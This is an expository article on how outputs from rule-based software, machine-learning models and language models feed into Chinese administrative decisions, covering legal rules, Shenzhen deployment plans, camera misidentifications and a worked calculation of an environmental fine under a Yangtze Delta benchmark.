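# Artificial intelligence outputs and officials' own judgement in Chinese administrative decisions

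## Platform outputs, official judgement and administrative decisions in China

Government bodies in China use software platforms to flag violations, check applications, calculate fines and draft official documents. A *platform output* is anything such a system produces about a case: a flag, a score, a classification, a proposed result or a draft text. An official usually signs the result, which then binds the person or firm concerned. The practical question is whether the official may simply adopt the output, and what would make that irresponsible.

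An official who checks a platform's output and agrees with it has still decided the case, and using the software does not make the decision worse. The problem arises when the law requires the official to weigh something and the official relies on the output instead. *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* (Fu Chuangyu, 2025), an article on when the law should permit full automation, describes a 2015 traffic case in Zhuhai, Guangdong, in which this happened. Local rules set a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for drivers who obstructed traffic by staying at the scene of an accident when they should have left. The police platform had a preset fine of 500 yuan for the offence. Although this was within the legal range, the city's intermediate court held the fine unlawful because the police had not considered all the circumstances relevant to the amount.

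The *official's judgement* was missing. This is the official's personal assessment of facts, law and fairness. It is called "subjective judgement" in Chinese discussion, a term that sounds like whim or bias in English but is more neutral in Chinese. Rules in the city of Dezhou, for instance, reserve "smart approval" mainly for repetitive steps that involve no subjective judgement, meaning that nobody has to evaluate anything.

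### Administrative decisions and policy decisions

An *administrative decision* (行政决定) is a government body's binding decision on a particular person or firm, such as a licence, a benefit or a fine. A *policy decision* (行政决策) is a government body's choice of a plan, rule or project that affects many people. The Chinese terms differ by one character, and both can be translated as "administrative decision". Chinese authors also mix them. Fu's article is about individual cases but uses 行政决策 when describing how a model such as DeepSeek might supply the facts for a decision. In *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, the legal scholar Xixin Wang also uses the policy term in the Chinese for "automated administrative/public decisions", and adds that the phrase is an academic term not used in formal legal documents.

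Song and Meng (2018), in *人工智能在行政治理中的作用及其法律控制*, treat policy formation and individual decisions separately, and the standard for a good output differs between the two. For a policy, software can simulate several options and estimate the costs and effects of each, and a forecast that is right on average may work well. Such a forecast is no basis for fining a particular restaurant, whose owner can ask what the restaurant itself did wrong. The subject here is administrative decisions, and policy decisions are discussed only briefly.

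Chinese officials use the term "administrative enforcement" (行政执法) more broadly than the English suggests. Guangdong's office for law-based administration (2017) lists its forms as penalties, licences, compulsory measures, levies, requisitions, benefit payments, confirmations, registrations, rulings and inspections.

### Where an official's judgement enters a case

Fu breaks an administrative decision into four steps: establishing the facts, interpreting the conditions in the law, matching the facts to those conditions, and deciding the legal consequence. The steps overlap, and judgement enters at four points rather than belonging neatly to any one step. The Zhuhai rule can illustrate all four points.

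The official first has to find out what happened, including whether the car could still move and whether it held anyone up. Cameras and databases can supply much of the material, but a person still has to decide whether to trust it. Under Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, an agency may use records from electronic monitoring equipment as evidence for a penalty only if it has checked them itself.

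"Obstructed traffic" is an *open legal term*, a word or phrase in a statute that someone must interpret before applying it to a case. Rules that look mechanical also need interpretation. Fu cites a dispute over whether a car runs a red light when only part of it crosses the stop line. A court in Taizhou, Jiangsu, held that it does, because even a partial crossing interferes with people who have the green light. Song and Meng point to harder terms, such as "public interest", "necessity" and "special hardship", which require officials to weigh considerations and sometimes to make a prediction. They also note that such terms occur in decisions where the law leaves no choice about the result. Those decisions therefore still require judgement.

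*Discretion* is the room the law leaves an official to choose whether to act and which result to impose. In Zhuhai, it was the range from 200 to 500 yuan. To narrow such ranges, agencies publish *discretion benchmarks* (裁量基准), rules that divide the permitted penalties into steps tied to listed circumstances. The State Council's General Office (2022) describes them as concrete standards that refine and quantify flexible provisions. It wanted them because agencies were punishing similar cases differently. A programmer can turn a benchmark into a calculation.

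Finally, an official may notice facts that the rules did not foresee. Suppose the driver had stayed put to keep an injured passenger still until the ambulance came. The input form may have no field for that. Song and Meng worry about officials who reduce a complicated case to a few parameters and let the computer dispense a decision like a vending machine. A language model that reads the whole file might detect this detail, but a form with fixed fields can capture it only if its designer thought of injured passengers.

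### Three kinds of system

The simplest platforms run on fixed rules. Programmers translate legal conditions into if-then instructions, such as rejecting a proposed company name if it contains a banned word. Fu describes automated licensing of sole traders as working largely this way. The system compares the application with a list of barred names, an address database and a built-in menu of business activities, and uses face recognition to confirm who is applying. The same input gives the same result, and a person with access to the code can trace why.

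Such a system goes wrong when programmers misread the law, replace a legal rule with a cruder one that is easier to code, or accurately code a bad rule. Fu argues that rigid results often come from the benchmark itself, and that an official applying it by hand would reach them too. That is a fair point, but software quickly repeats the mistake in every case it handles.

Models trained on past data pick up statistical patterns from earlier cases, without anyone writing out a rule, and return a probability or a category. These outputs suit the targeting of inspections, where Song and Meng see a use for estimates of how likely violations are and where they will occur. They report that in early 2018 Shanghai's food regulator analysed data from delivery platforms to pick out high-risk restaurants. Inspectors then visited these restaurants and found some badly managed or unlicensed. The regulator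 used the analysis only to decide where to inspect, and the inspectors established the violations.

Fu identifies unrepresentative samples, wrong labels and distorted variables as weaknesses in the data, and adds that a model can miss a person's particular circumstances. Song and Meng note that even the designers may not know how a machine-learning system reached its result. Errors can also reinforce themselves, because if inspectors visit only the places the model flags, the next round of training data will contain violations only from those places.

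Large language models like DeepSeek also learn from past data, but they train on enormous quantities of text and produce text, such as an answer to a legal question, a summary of a file or a draft penalty notice. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD) offers one for enforcement work. Its project page, *Enforcement Model*, describes training on a large body of past enforcement records and lists inconsistent enforcement as one of the problems the model should solve. Those records contain the same inconsistency, so the model's success in reducing it depends heavily on how well the institute cleans the data first.

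Fu tested DeepSeek on the facts of a real environmental penalty from Baiyin, in Gansu province. The model applied the correct law, drew on benchmarks and similar cases, and proposed a fine close to the one the officials had imposed. The result is striking, but one case cannot show how often the model would fail over a thousand. Language models have known failures that are a problem for legal work. They can cite a provision that does not exist, add a fact that is not in the file, or answer the same question differently on another day, and their drafts read just as smoothly when they are wrong.

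A real platform can use a trained model to read the number plate, a fixed table to look up the fine, and a language model to write the notice. Checking the notice means checking each part, because each fails in a different way.

### From technical assistance to the fully automated decision

In *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, Yu and Creemers classify these uses on a six-level scale borrowed from the researcher Ulrik Roehl. It runs from no automation, through systems that gather data, suggest procedural steps or support the decision, to automated and then autonomous decisions. A coarser division is enough for Chinese practice.

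| Degree | What the system does | What the official does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | Supplies or sorts material | Finds the facts, applies the law, chooses the result | A roadside device locates the car that honked |
| Partial automation | Proposes a result | Examines the proposal, then adopts or changes it | Gansu's calculator for environmental fines, in use since 2014 |
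| Fully automated decision | Issues the result | Nothing in the individual case | Instant licensing of sole traders |

A *fully automated decision* is one that takes effect without any official considering the individual case. Fu instead counts a decision as fully automated whenever the system determines the legal consequence, even if an official typed in the facts. Household registration for "high-level talent" in Shenzhen is a borderline case. The system grants registration by itself within seconds of an application, but only after officials have made the difficult assessment and certified the person as high-level talent.

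A signature alone does not establish where a case belongs on the scale. If an official clicks "confirm" on a proposed fine without opening the file, no one has considered the case, whatever the record shows. *Human review* means that an official examines the output before it takes effect and has the power to change it, which requires time to read the file and real permission to disagree. A decision to depart from the output is an *override*.

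Researchers have named several ways that officials' review of system outputs can fail. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow an output when it matches what one already believes and to ignore it otherwise. *Blame avoidance* means arranging or describing a decision so that responsibility for a bad result falls on someone or something else. Liu, Zheng and Cao (2024), in *算法行政*, a review of 58 English-language papers on algorithms in public administration, found research on officials' selective adherence to predictions that fit their stereotypes. They also cite a case study of local justice agencies in which decision-makers could use risk scores to shift blame onto software. Liu and colleagues call for research in China's institutional setting, so these findings are at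 best a guide to what might happen there.

### The official push from 2019 to 2026

Local governments began before the central government gave a clear instruction. Gansu had its calculator in 2014, while the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its broad plans for big data in 2015 and for artificial intelligence in 2017. In January 2019 its General Office released document 118 of 2018, which called for intelligent systems to assist officials with discretion in enforcement. The document mainly dealt with three other duties, which were publishing enforcement information, recording the whole enforcement process, and having legal staff review major decisions. Provinces turned these duties into targets. Jiangsu's provincial government office (2019) set a target in *江苏省全面推行行政执法公示制度执法全过程记录制度重大执法决定法制审核制度实施方案* for 80 per cent of enforcement agencies to apply them by the end of 2019.

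One motive was control over officials. Yu and Creemers observe that automation may reduce local officials' discretion, and with it corruption, by taking decisions away from them or exposing them to more scrutiny. The General Office's 2022 document on benchmarks also addresses uneven enforcement. It set the end of 2023 as the deadline for a basic benchmark system, according to China Daily's *Govt to regulate administrative discretion* (2022). In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued *全国行政执法监督信息系统建设规范* (2025), a technical standard for a national information system to supervise enforcement.

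By then, language models had changed what agencies could use a platform to do. In early 2025, local governments were connecting DeepSeek to their systems. On 26 August, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which covers almost the whole economy and sets a goal for AI to play a clearly stronger role in public governance by 2027. In October, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which limit large models in government to assisting officials, a rule called *supportive positioning* (辅助型定位).

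Some ambitions for AI in government already went beyond that rule. In December 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University, in *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), described government "agents" as systems that perceive their environment, decide independently, call up tools and carry out tasks. They judged that these agents were moving from proof of concept towards large-scale use. It is hard to see how a system that decides independently only assists, unless an official still has the last word on each case. Suppliers were also promoting more modest uses. Alibaba Cloud's March 2026 slide deck, *数字政府2.0* (2026), lists help with enforcement and document drafting. Such sales material is evidence of what vendors offer, but much weaker evidence of what officials use.

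The law has developed more slowly. Wang finds no national legislation that defines an automated administrative decision. On 31 July 2026, Chongqing's municipal government issued its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, which sets 2030 as the target for a largely complete framework for AI safety and regulation, three years after the national target for a stronger AI role in governance.

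## How platform outputs enter the decision

There is no systematic empirical research on what share of China's administrative decisions pass through a platform before an official signs them, according to Wang (2026), in *China*, but Wang has no doubt that agencies already automate parts of their decisions. The most detailed public descriptions come from Shenzhen, which has published two lists of fifty government uses of AI each. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, a "City + AI" list, also covers state-owned firms, while *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单* covers only government. An entry typically gives the office that wants the tool, the work it should do and sometimes a target. Most entries are plans, so they are good evidence of how designers expect an output to reach an official but poor evidence of how often the output is wrong.

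### Applications and benefits

Instant approval is the most direct way for a platform's output to become a decision. When a sole trader's name, address and type of business pass the automated checks, the licence is issued without any official seeing or signing the case.

People still made judgements, but they did so earlier, when they decided which names to bar and which addresses to accept as business premises. Mistakes at that stage carry through to the automated decision. If officials in Shenzhen certify the wrong person as "high-level talent", the system registers that person a few seconds later. An out-of-date address database can block a shopkeeper whose building is new. This is a realistic worry, since Wang describes government data as fragmented and the State Council's 2016 data-sharing rules as far from fully implemented.

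Other projects in Shenzhen leave the final step to an official. In Qianhai, a development zone in the city, the authority wants software to help both applicants and the government with construction permits. For applicants, it fills in key data, checks the documents and suggests corrections. For the government, it carries out a first review, moves data between systems and helps produce the permit. The official therefore receives an application that the software has helped to write and has already checked. If the software misreads a floor area on a drawing, it could enter the wrong figure in the form and then find that the form and the drawing agree. The official would have to open the drawing to catch the error.

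The city's science and technology bureau plans a tool that would compare research proposals, including text that an applicant has turned into a chart to hide copying, and draft the conclusion of the first review. In the government-only list, the bureau expects approvals to become 60 per cent more efficient and deliberate duplicate applications to fall by 30 per cent. It gives no figure for honest applicants whom the tool might wrongly flag. A team continuing its own earlier project would be at obvious risk, because its new proposal should resemble the old one.

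Social security agencies handle large numbers of claims, and much of the work is comparing documents. On 9 July 2026 the labour ministry issued opinions on the uses of AI it wants to see in this area, according to Trivium China's *Labor regulator addresses AI's role in HR and social security* (2026). The UN's International Labour Organization is also favourable, and its *Good Practices in Social Security in China (2)* (2024) presents a laboratory in Nanning, Guangxi, as a successful collaboration between central and local government. Malaysiakini reported that a speaker named Zhai claimed robotic process automation, software that repeats a clerk's clicks and typing, had raised efficiency fivefold. Zhai added that AI should be a facilitator, not a replacement.

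A fivefold gain in efficiency refers to speed, so an office that handles five times as many claims can report it even if it also makes five times as many mistakes.

In the Shenzhen Municipal Government's "City + AI" list, the city's health insurance bureau proposes that the system process data at night and staff verify the results by day. This should raise the number of checks from 20 to 40 a day. If the number of staff and their hours stay the same, they will have half as much time for each case. That may be enough if the system has already done the tedious searching, but it is too little if the reviewer has to reconstruct the case to find out whether the output is right.

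### How a mark on a medical bill becomes a refused payment

Much can depend on that review, as with the human resources and social security bureau's tool for work-injury claims. Work-injury insurance pays for treating the injury, while ordinary medical insurance covers other illnesses, so someone has to go through each bill and separate the two. In the government-only list, the bureau wants a model that can read both images and text to do the first sorting.

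Staff who review the claims use the tool to filter out charges unrelated to the injury. It reads the medical invoice and the itemised list of outpatient and inpatient charges, and draws on a collection of regulations, a set of typical cases and a knowledge graph, which is a map of linked facts such as which treatments go with which injuries. The bureau's stated aims are to make the reviewers' work faster and to prevent losses to the insurance fund.

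The entry describes a tool still to be built and does not cover what happens after the tool filters out an item, so the later steps described here are an inference from how a claim would ordinarily proceed. In a hypothetical case, a courier with diabetes breaks a wrist at work and needs surgery.

| Item on the bill | Yuan | Tool's mark | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery and metal plate | 16,000 | Related | Pay |
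| X-rays | 600 | Related | Pay |
| Blood sugar tests before and after surgery | 400 | Unrelated | Pay, because the surgeon needed them to operate safely |
| Diabetes tablets for the next three months | 900 | Unrelated | Do not pay from this fund |

The tool is right about the tablets but wrong about the blood sugar tests, because its map connects those tests with diabetes but not with a broken wrist. The explanation for the tests is in the surgeon's notes, which the bureau does not list among the tool's inputs. The tool could therefore make this mistake even if it read every document it receives perfectly.

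The next step depends on what the reviewer's screen shows. If it shows the whole bill, with the two tests highlighted and a reason beside each, the reviewer can at least question them. If the tool has already removed the tests, the reviewer sees only the other two charges and a total of 16,600 yuan, all of which are correct. The reviewer approves the claim, and the fund pays 16,600 yuan instead of 17,000, so the courier loses 400 yuan. No official considered whether to refuse the tests, and the reviewer may honestly remember the case as an approval.

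To prevent this, the reviewer would have to reopen the original bill, notice the missing tests and ask for the surgeon's notes. That is a lot to expect over 400 yuan, especially from someone whose workload was set on the assumption that the tool saves time. If the reviewer doesn't catch the mistake, the courier has to, which requires a statement listing the deductions and enough medical knowledge to dispute one.

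The opposite error would leave the diabetes tablets in the claim and cost the fund 900 yuan. The bureau says it aims to prevent losses, which gives the tool's designers a reason to look for that error. The entry mentions no comparable reason to look for wrongful deductions, and no target or error rate for either kind of error. The bureau also hopes to adapt the tool to other medical insurance reviews and other cities, which would spread the faulty link.

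Yu and Creemers want researchers to study failures of automated decisions in their local setting, and their volume includes a chapter on such failures in China by the legal scholar Xin Dai. Dai reproduces an archery comparison that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues used to separate two kinds of error. Arrows that land close together but away from the centre show bias, and arrows scattered across the target show noise. The blood sugar mistake is bias, because it would recur for every diabetic with a broken bone. A language model that marked the tests as unrelated on Monday and related on Tuesday would be noisy. A reviewer can spot noise fairly easily by comparing similar cases, but bias is harder to spot that way because similar cases all get the same wrong result.

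### Cameras and sensors

A camera fine begins with software that looks for a pattern, such as a hand held to the ear. When it finds one, the system keeps an image, and the number plate identifies the vehicle's owner. A police officer must then check the image before the police can use it as evidence for a fine. The officer can check only what the camera kept, which may not be enough to tell whether the driver committed an offence.

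On 20 May 2019 a driver surnamed Liu passed a camera in Jinan, Shandong. He had raised his hand to scratch the right side of his face, according to The Drive's *Smart traffic cam issues driver ticket for scratching his face*. Allen reported for the BBC in *Chinese driver gets ticket for scratching his face* that Liu then received a notice for driving while holding a phone, with a fine of 50 yuan, two points on his licence and the picture attached. Liu said no one would help him over the phone. He posted the picture online, and the traffic authority later cancelled the ticket. It explained that the system automatically identifies a driver's motion and then takes a photo.

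Allen does not report whether an officer looked at the picture before the notice went out, so either nobody reviewed it or the review failed. A review could easily have failed, because a still image of a hand against a cheek looks much the same whether or not there is a phone behind the hand. An officer who sees only the frame the software analysed has little basis for rejecting its result. Several frames, or a view from another angle, might have shown whether there was a phone.

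Liu complained by phone and then in public about a ticket for 50 yuan and two points. Other drivers may simply pay, so the number of cancelled tickets is a poor measure of the number of wrong ones.

In Ningbo, a public screen displayed a picture of Dong Mingzhu, the president of a large air-conditioner maker, with a caption accusing her of crossing on a red light. A camera had captured her face from an advertisement on a passing bus. Police admitted the mistake, deleted the alert and said technicians had upgraded the system to reduce false recognition, according to Identity Week's *Chinese state facial recognition wrongly shames businesswoman*. The system had identified her face correctly but failed to establish that a person was crossing the road. This would count as a success in a vendor's figure for face recognition, so an agency needs a separate figure for whether the violation happened.

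Video systems also misidentify vehicles. Shenzhen's transport bureau says heavy rain and fog cause such errors, and hopes to raise accuracy to 92 per cent by adding radar and signals from electronic toll devices. The project, which is on the government-only list, is for managing traffic. If police used identifications of that accuracy to issue fines, about eight in every hundred cases would start with the wrong vehicle, so checking the plate would be as important as checking the offence.

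Noise from building sites needs more calculation before an official has anything to review. The environment bureau plans to combine noise, vibration and video data to detect sites that work outside permitted hours or exceed the sound limit. The system would collect the evidence, write a report and send it to enforcement officers, who could tell the site to stop without going there. Microphones beside a building site also pick up traffic noise. According to Shenzhen Municipal Government's "City + AI" list, the software will estimate background noise from periods without construction, then calculate how much noise the site itself makes.

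Decibels are logarithmic, so the software cannot simply subtract one reading from the other. The standard formula is:

site noise = 10 × log₁₀(10^(measured level/10) − 10^)

Suppose the limit is 55 decibels and the microphone records 58. If the background noise is 55 decibels, the site contributes about 55.0 and is at the limit. If the background is 53, the site contributes about 56.3 and is in violation. The result therefore depends on the background figure, and so on whether the software correctly recognised when nobody was building. To check this, an officer needs the background figure and the periods used to calculate it, as well as the reading and the limit.

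The bureau aims to identify violations with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but when violations are rare, most of the reports from such a system could still be wrong. Suppose it monitors 2,000 site-nights, 100 of which involve a violation, and judges 85 per cent of both lawful and unlawful nights correctly. It would flag 85 real violations and 285 lawful nights, so an officer who adopted all 370 reports would be right only 23 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and the bureau does not define how it measures accuracy.

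An enforcement officer would still have to sign any penalty, but the instruction to stop work comes earlier. Halting a site in the middle of pouring concrete causes a loss even if the officer later drops the case.

### Alerts that decide whom to inspect

An alert that only sends an inspector to look at something is safer, because the official then signs a decision based on new evidence the inspector has collected. Shenzhen's planning and natural resources bureau wants such a system for land the government has already supplied to developers. Drones would photograph the sites, and the system would compare the pictures with official records and inspection rules and send the bureau's staff regular reports and warnings. The bureau hopes to cut the time for inspection and response from months to days.

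Some warnings concern things a drone can see, such as a building that occupies more land than the developer has permission to use. Another concerns developers who *intend* to leave land idle, but a photograph cannot show intent. An empty site may belong to a speculator or to a builder waiting for another office to issue a permit. The warning is useful if it prompts the inspector to find out which, but it becomes dangerous if the inspector copies the word "intends" into the report without anyone having asked.

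An alert can also have consequences before any inspection. The industry bureau plans to monitor firms between the approval of a subsidy and its payment, using registration records, operating status, credit records and financial changes. According to the government-only list, this is meant to stop firms from obtaining money improperly after their circumstances change. If an official holds the payment whenever an alert appears, the alert works as a refusal for as long as the hold lasts. A credit record that another agency has failed to update would be enough to cause a hold.

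Some alerts rely partly on data that people enter by hand. Yu and Creemers describe the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a massive database that combines automatically collected personal data with information entered by neighbourhood "grid" workers. These workers' entries can contain mistakes or reflect grudges. When an entry contributes to a warning, the official who receives the warning may be unable to tell which information came from a sensor and which from a grid worker.

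Inspectors discover false alarms when they arrive and find nothing, but missed violations usually go unnoticed. The agency can learn about them only by also inspecting some places the system did not flag, and the published descriptions of the land and subsidy projects include no such check.

### Language models that sort, draft and suggest

Language models are often used at the start of a case, when someone calls or complains. Shenzhen's police want an "AI co-pilot" for 110, the emergency number. It would extract the main details from a call, work out which police district is responsible and fill in a standard form, even when the caller speaks a dialect or the line is poor. The call is a good time to catch mistakes, because the call-taker would see the completed form while still on the phone, whereas an officer who received it later would have only the form.

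For ordinary complaints, the city plans to use a model to give staff labels from an existing scheme, a short summary and a proposed department, all generated from the complaint text. Suppose a resident complains that a restaurant's extractor fan is loud and blows grease into her flat. The model could label this as noise, air pollution or a problem with the restaurant, and each label might lead to a different office. A wrong choice would probably delay the complaint, and the office that receives it could also close it as outside its powers, which to the resident would be a refusal.

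The routing tool in Shenzhen Municipal Government's "City + AI" list would also suggest merging complaints from the same person when their content is similar. This makes sense when someone reports the same broken streetlight five times, but it is a problem when a worker reports unpaid wages for March and then for April, because the complaints concern different debts even though they will look almost identical.

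Drafting brings the model closest to the signature. Shenzhen's justice bureau plans a system for street-level enforcement, starting with matters such as waste sorting and illegal posters. Officers would get a summary of the case and a draft penalty decision. The first version would rely on a knowledge base with 150,000 cases, and later versions on more than 200,000. The officer's job becomes editing, which is quicker than writing and in some ways harder. (A tool that also works out the amount of the fine raises further problems of its own.)

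The bureau wants to use face recognition to show officers a person's past violations for reference. If the system matches the wrong face, someone else's record appears in the file, and an officer may treat a first offence as a repeat offence. The draft would then contain a false fact that the file appears to support, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

The justice bureau aims for 70 per cent of draft penalty decisions to be accurate in the first stage, rising to at least 90 per cent. It does not define "accurate", so a draft with one wrong date might count as a failure or as mostly right.

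The same system would also review documents for mistakes. In the first stage, the bureau wants at least 80 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall across 45 points of review. Precision is the share of the system's warnings that are correct, and recall is the share of real mistakes that it finds. In a batch of documents with 32 mistakes, a system that just met these targets would issue 30 warnings, of which 24 would be correct and 6 would be false alarms, and it would miss 8 mistakes. An officer who corrected only the mistakes on the system's list would sign documents that still contained those 8. The system may miss more in practice if the same model wrote the drafts, since a model that applies a provision wrongly when drafting is likely to repeat the error when checking.

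The market regulator combines several of these functions in what it calls a "digital-intelligent person". It would route work orders, look up laws and similar cases for inspectors, and suggest how to handle a case. The regulator expects 31 per cent fewer defeats in administrative reviews and lawsuits, and no procedural violations. Better decisions could explain such a drop in defeats, but so could better paperwork, because a well-drafted decision is harder to overturn even when the inspector got the facts wrong.

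It is unclear how many such systems officials now use every day. Local governments were connecting DeepSeek to their platforms in early 2025, but it may be used for anything from answering questions on a website to drafting penalties. The October 2025 guidelines limit all of these models to assisting officials, which doesn't settle how much of the work officials still do themselves.

### Promised speed and measured accuracy

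Of the six planned Shenzhen tools below, three have a numerical target for correctness and three have none.

| Planned tool | Target for speed or workload | Target for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Work-injury bills | Faster review, no figure | None |
| Research proposals | 60 per cent more efficient approval | None |
| Health insurance checks | 40 a day instead of 20 | None |
| Building-site noise | Faster response, no figure | Above 85 per cent |
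| Market regulator's work orders | At least 90 per cent less handling time | Routing above 95 per cent accurate |
| Draft penalty decisions | Greater efficiency, no figure | 70 per cent, later at least 90 per cent |

All of these are the hopes of offices that want the tools. Neither list gives a measured error rate for any tool or names an outside body that will test them. The closest thing to an operating record is for software that helps check building designs. By October 2024 it had examined 377 projects with a total floor area of more than 7 million square metres, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Government. These figures show that the software was used, but not how many dangerous designs it missed or how many sound ones it flagged.

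An agency may also find it hard to measure errors itself. Private technology companies usually help develop the systems under contract, as Wang notes, so the staff who sign the decisions may not have the logs or test data.

The bureau could test the work-injury tool simply, by having experienced reviewers assess a random sample of bills without seeing the tool's marks. It could then count the related items the tool removed and the unrelated items it left in. It should make the same count for the payments officials approved with the tool's help. If the courier's 400 yuan is missing from the approved payment as well as from the tool's output, the human review did not correct the error.

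## Turning discretion over penalties into a calculation

Other people make most of the choices behind a platform's proposed fine before an official opens the case. Legislators set the lowest and highest amounts, an agency publishes a discretion benchmark, and programmers turn the benchmark into fields and a formula.

### From a range to a score

Statutory penalty ranges can be very wide. China's Ecological and Environmental Code allows a fine of 100,000 to 1,000,000 yuan for exceeding an emission limit, so two officers could lawfully fine the same factory amounts that differ tenfold. In its 2022 document, the State Council's General Office complained that some penalties were far too light or far too heavy. It partly blamed existing benchmarks, saying that it was unclear who could issue them, that agencies drafted them irregularly, and that some of the ranges were unreasonable. The document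 requires every benchmark to have a basis in law. Agencies may not use benchmarks to add to people's obligations, according to a summary on the central government's English-language website.

The environment ministry's 2019 guidance, *关于进一步规范适用环境行政处罚自由裁量权的指导意见*, had already told provinces what their penalty benchmarks should take into account: the pollution and its social effects, the offender's fault, how the violation was committed, what it harmed, whether it was a repeat, and what the offender did to put it right. It also encourages agencies to build electronic systems that follow the benchmarks strictly and change whenever the benchmarks change. Provinces do revise their rules, as Hubei did in May 2025 with 湖北省生态环境厅's *湖北省生态环境行政处罚裁量基准规定（2025年修订版）* (2025), and an agency that doesn't then update its system will calculate fines from the old rule.

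The ministry also promised to add a penalty calculator to its national case-handling system, to simulate fines for local officials' reference. The guidance's annex, *部分常用环境违法行为自由裁量参考基准及计算方法*, explains the method. An official grades each circumstance from 1 (minor) to 5 (serious). Some circumstances are specific to the offence, such as how far a discharge exceeded the limit, and others apply to every offence, such as the number of violations in two years. The calculator adds up the grades in each group and uses a function of the two totals to calculate an amount. It then adjusts that amount with corrections from −2 to 2, keeping it within the statutory range. Immediate correction of the violation and full repair of the environmental damage each score −2.

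The annex does not give the function's coefficients, so a factory owner could not use it to check a fine. Local formulas can be simpler. Hunan's rules, *湖南省生态环境保护行政处罚裁量权基准规定（2021版）* (2021), add a starting percentage to a percentage for each circumstance, then multiply the total by the statutory maximum.

Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui share a benchmark for the Yangtze River Delta. Their joint rules replaced four separate sets in June 2024, and in 2026 the region put out a revised draft for comment, *长江三角洲区域生态环境行政处罚裁量规则（征求意见稿）*. Its formula is short enough to work by hand:

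fine = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × total score

### A fine of 415,000 yuan

Suppose the equipment that cleans the exhaust from a furniture factory's boiler fails, and dust and sulphur dioxide both exceed the limits. The scores for this example come from the draft's table for chimney emissions.

| Circumstance | In this case | Score | Added to the fine (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutants over the limit | Two | 4% | 36,000 |
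| Toxic pollutants | None | 0% | 0 |
| Worst excess | 120 per cent above the limit | 8% | 72,000 |
| Exhaust flow | 30,000 cubic metres an hour | 8% | 72,000 |
| Location | Mixed residential and commercial area | 3% | 27,000 |
| Timing | Yellow air-pollution alert | 7% | 63,000 |
| Violations in two years, including this one | Two | 5% | 45,000 |
| Effect on neighbours | None found | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | | **35%** | **315,000** |

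The fine is 100,000 + 900,000 × 0.35 = 415,000 yuan. A factory with the worst result in every row would score 100 per cent and pay the maximum.

An officer or the factory's owner can check this in a few minutes with a calculator and the measurements. The steps produce some odd results. At 99 per cent above the limit, the factory would have scored 4 per cent for the excess and paid 379,000 yuan. One more percentage point would have raised the fine by 36,000 yuan, but the next 199 would have added nothing, because the same step runs from 100 per cent to just under 300.

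Officials can also measure the excess by how many hours the monitor recorded it, and if size and duration fall on different steps of the table, the heavier step applies. Two hours over the limit falls on the lowest step, which scores zero. The factory still gets 8 per cent because of the 120 per cent reading, the same as it would get after eleven hours.

The 45,000 yuan for a second violation may also surprise the owner. *长三角区域生态环境违法行为行政处罚裁量基准表*, another version of the Delta tables with the same scores for this offence, counts earlier violations that were too minor to punish. If the factory once filed a document late and the bureau did not punish it, the late filing now raises its fine for smoke. A platform can retrieve the number of earlier violations automatically, but a reviewer has to open the old file to see what they were.

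The weights do not follow from the statute. For building without environmental approval, the draft gives a violation lasting a year or more 14 per cent in an ordinary case, while the other version gives 24 per cent. For a large project, where the fine ranges from 200,000 to 1,000,000 yuan, that difference comes to 80,000 yuan. There may be good reasons for the change, since the drafters also removed a row and had to redistribute its points. But the drafters still chose the numbers, and an official who treats the total as a measurement of guilt is deferring to their choice.

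### What the form leaves out

Suppose the factory's manager saw the alarm, shut the boiler down within two hours even though this stopped production, and paid a crew to repair the equipment overnight. The table has no row for these actions. The other version of the tables mentions prompt correction in its notes on neighbours, where it can help keep the score low, but the factory already has zero there. The total score therefore stays at 35 per cent and the proposed fine at 415,000 yuan.

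Yet the draft's own articles list the offender's fault and efforts to correct the violation among the circumstances officials should consider. Under Article 8, officials must give a lighter (从轻) or mitigated (减轻) penalty when an offender actively takes corrective measures and eliminates or lessens the harm. A lighter penalty stays within the statutory range, and the reduction should generally not exceed 20 per cent of the width of the range, here 180,000 yuan. A mitigated penalty goes below the statutory minimum, generally by no more than half of that minimum.

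| What the official concludes | Fine |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the table matters | 415,000 yuan |
| The manager lessened the harm, and a lighter penalty is right | Generally at least 235,000 yuan |
| The manager lessened the harm, and a mitigated penalty is right | Generally 50,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| The factory has proved that it was not at fault | None |

The formula cannot choose between the rows, because Article 8 gives the same grounds for a lighter and a mitigated penalty. The official must decide how much leniency the manager's actions deserve, and the two results are at least 135,000 yuan apart. The official must also interpret the ground itself. Shutting the boiler down plainly reduced the pollution, but a repair that merely let production resume the next morning is a weaker case, because the bureau would have ordered it anyway.

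The last row comes from Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law. An agency must not penalise a violation that was minor, promptly corrected and harmless. It may waive the penalty for a first violation with slight harm if the offender corrected it promptly. It also must not penalise a party with enough evidence to prove it was not at fault, unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The Delta draft repeats that officials must apply such exemptions even when the violation is not on the region's own list of minor ones.

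The factory's violation would probably not qualify as minor. The ministry's guidance says officials may excuse, for example, water pollution that lasts no more than two hours, exceeds the limit by less than 10 per cent, involves less than a tenth of a tonne of wastewater a day and is put right the same day. The boiler was 120 per cent over the limit during an alert, which is far more serious, and the factory's earlier lapse rules out leniency for a first violation. Lack of fault, which the table also omits, is a more promising defence. If the manager could show that the equipment was new, regularly serviced and had a hidden manufacturing defect, the correct fine might be zero.

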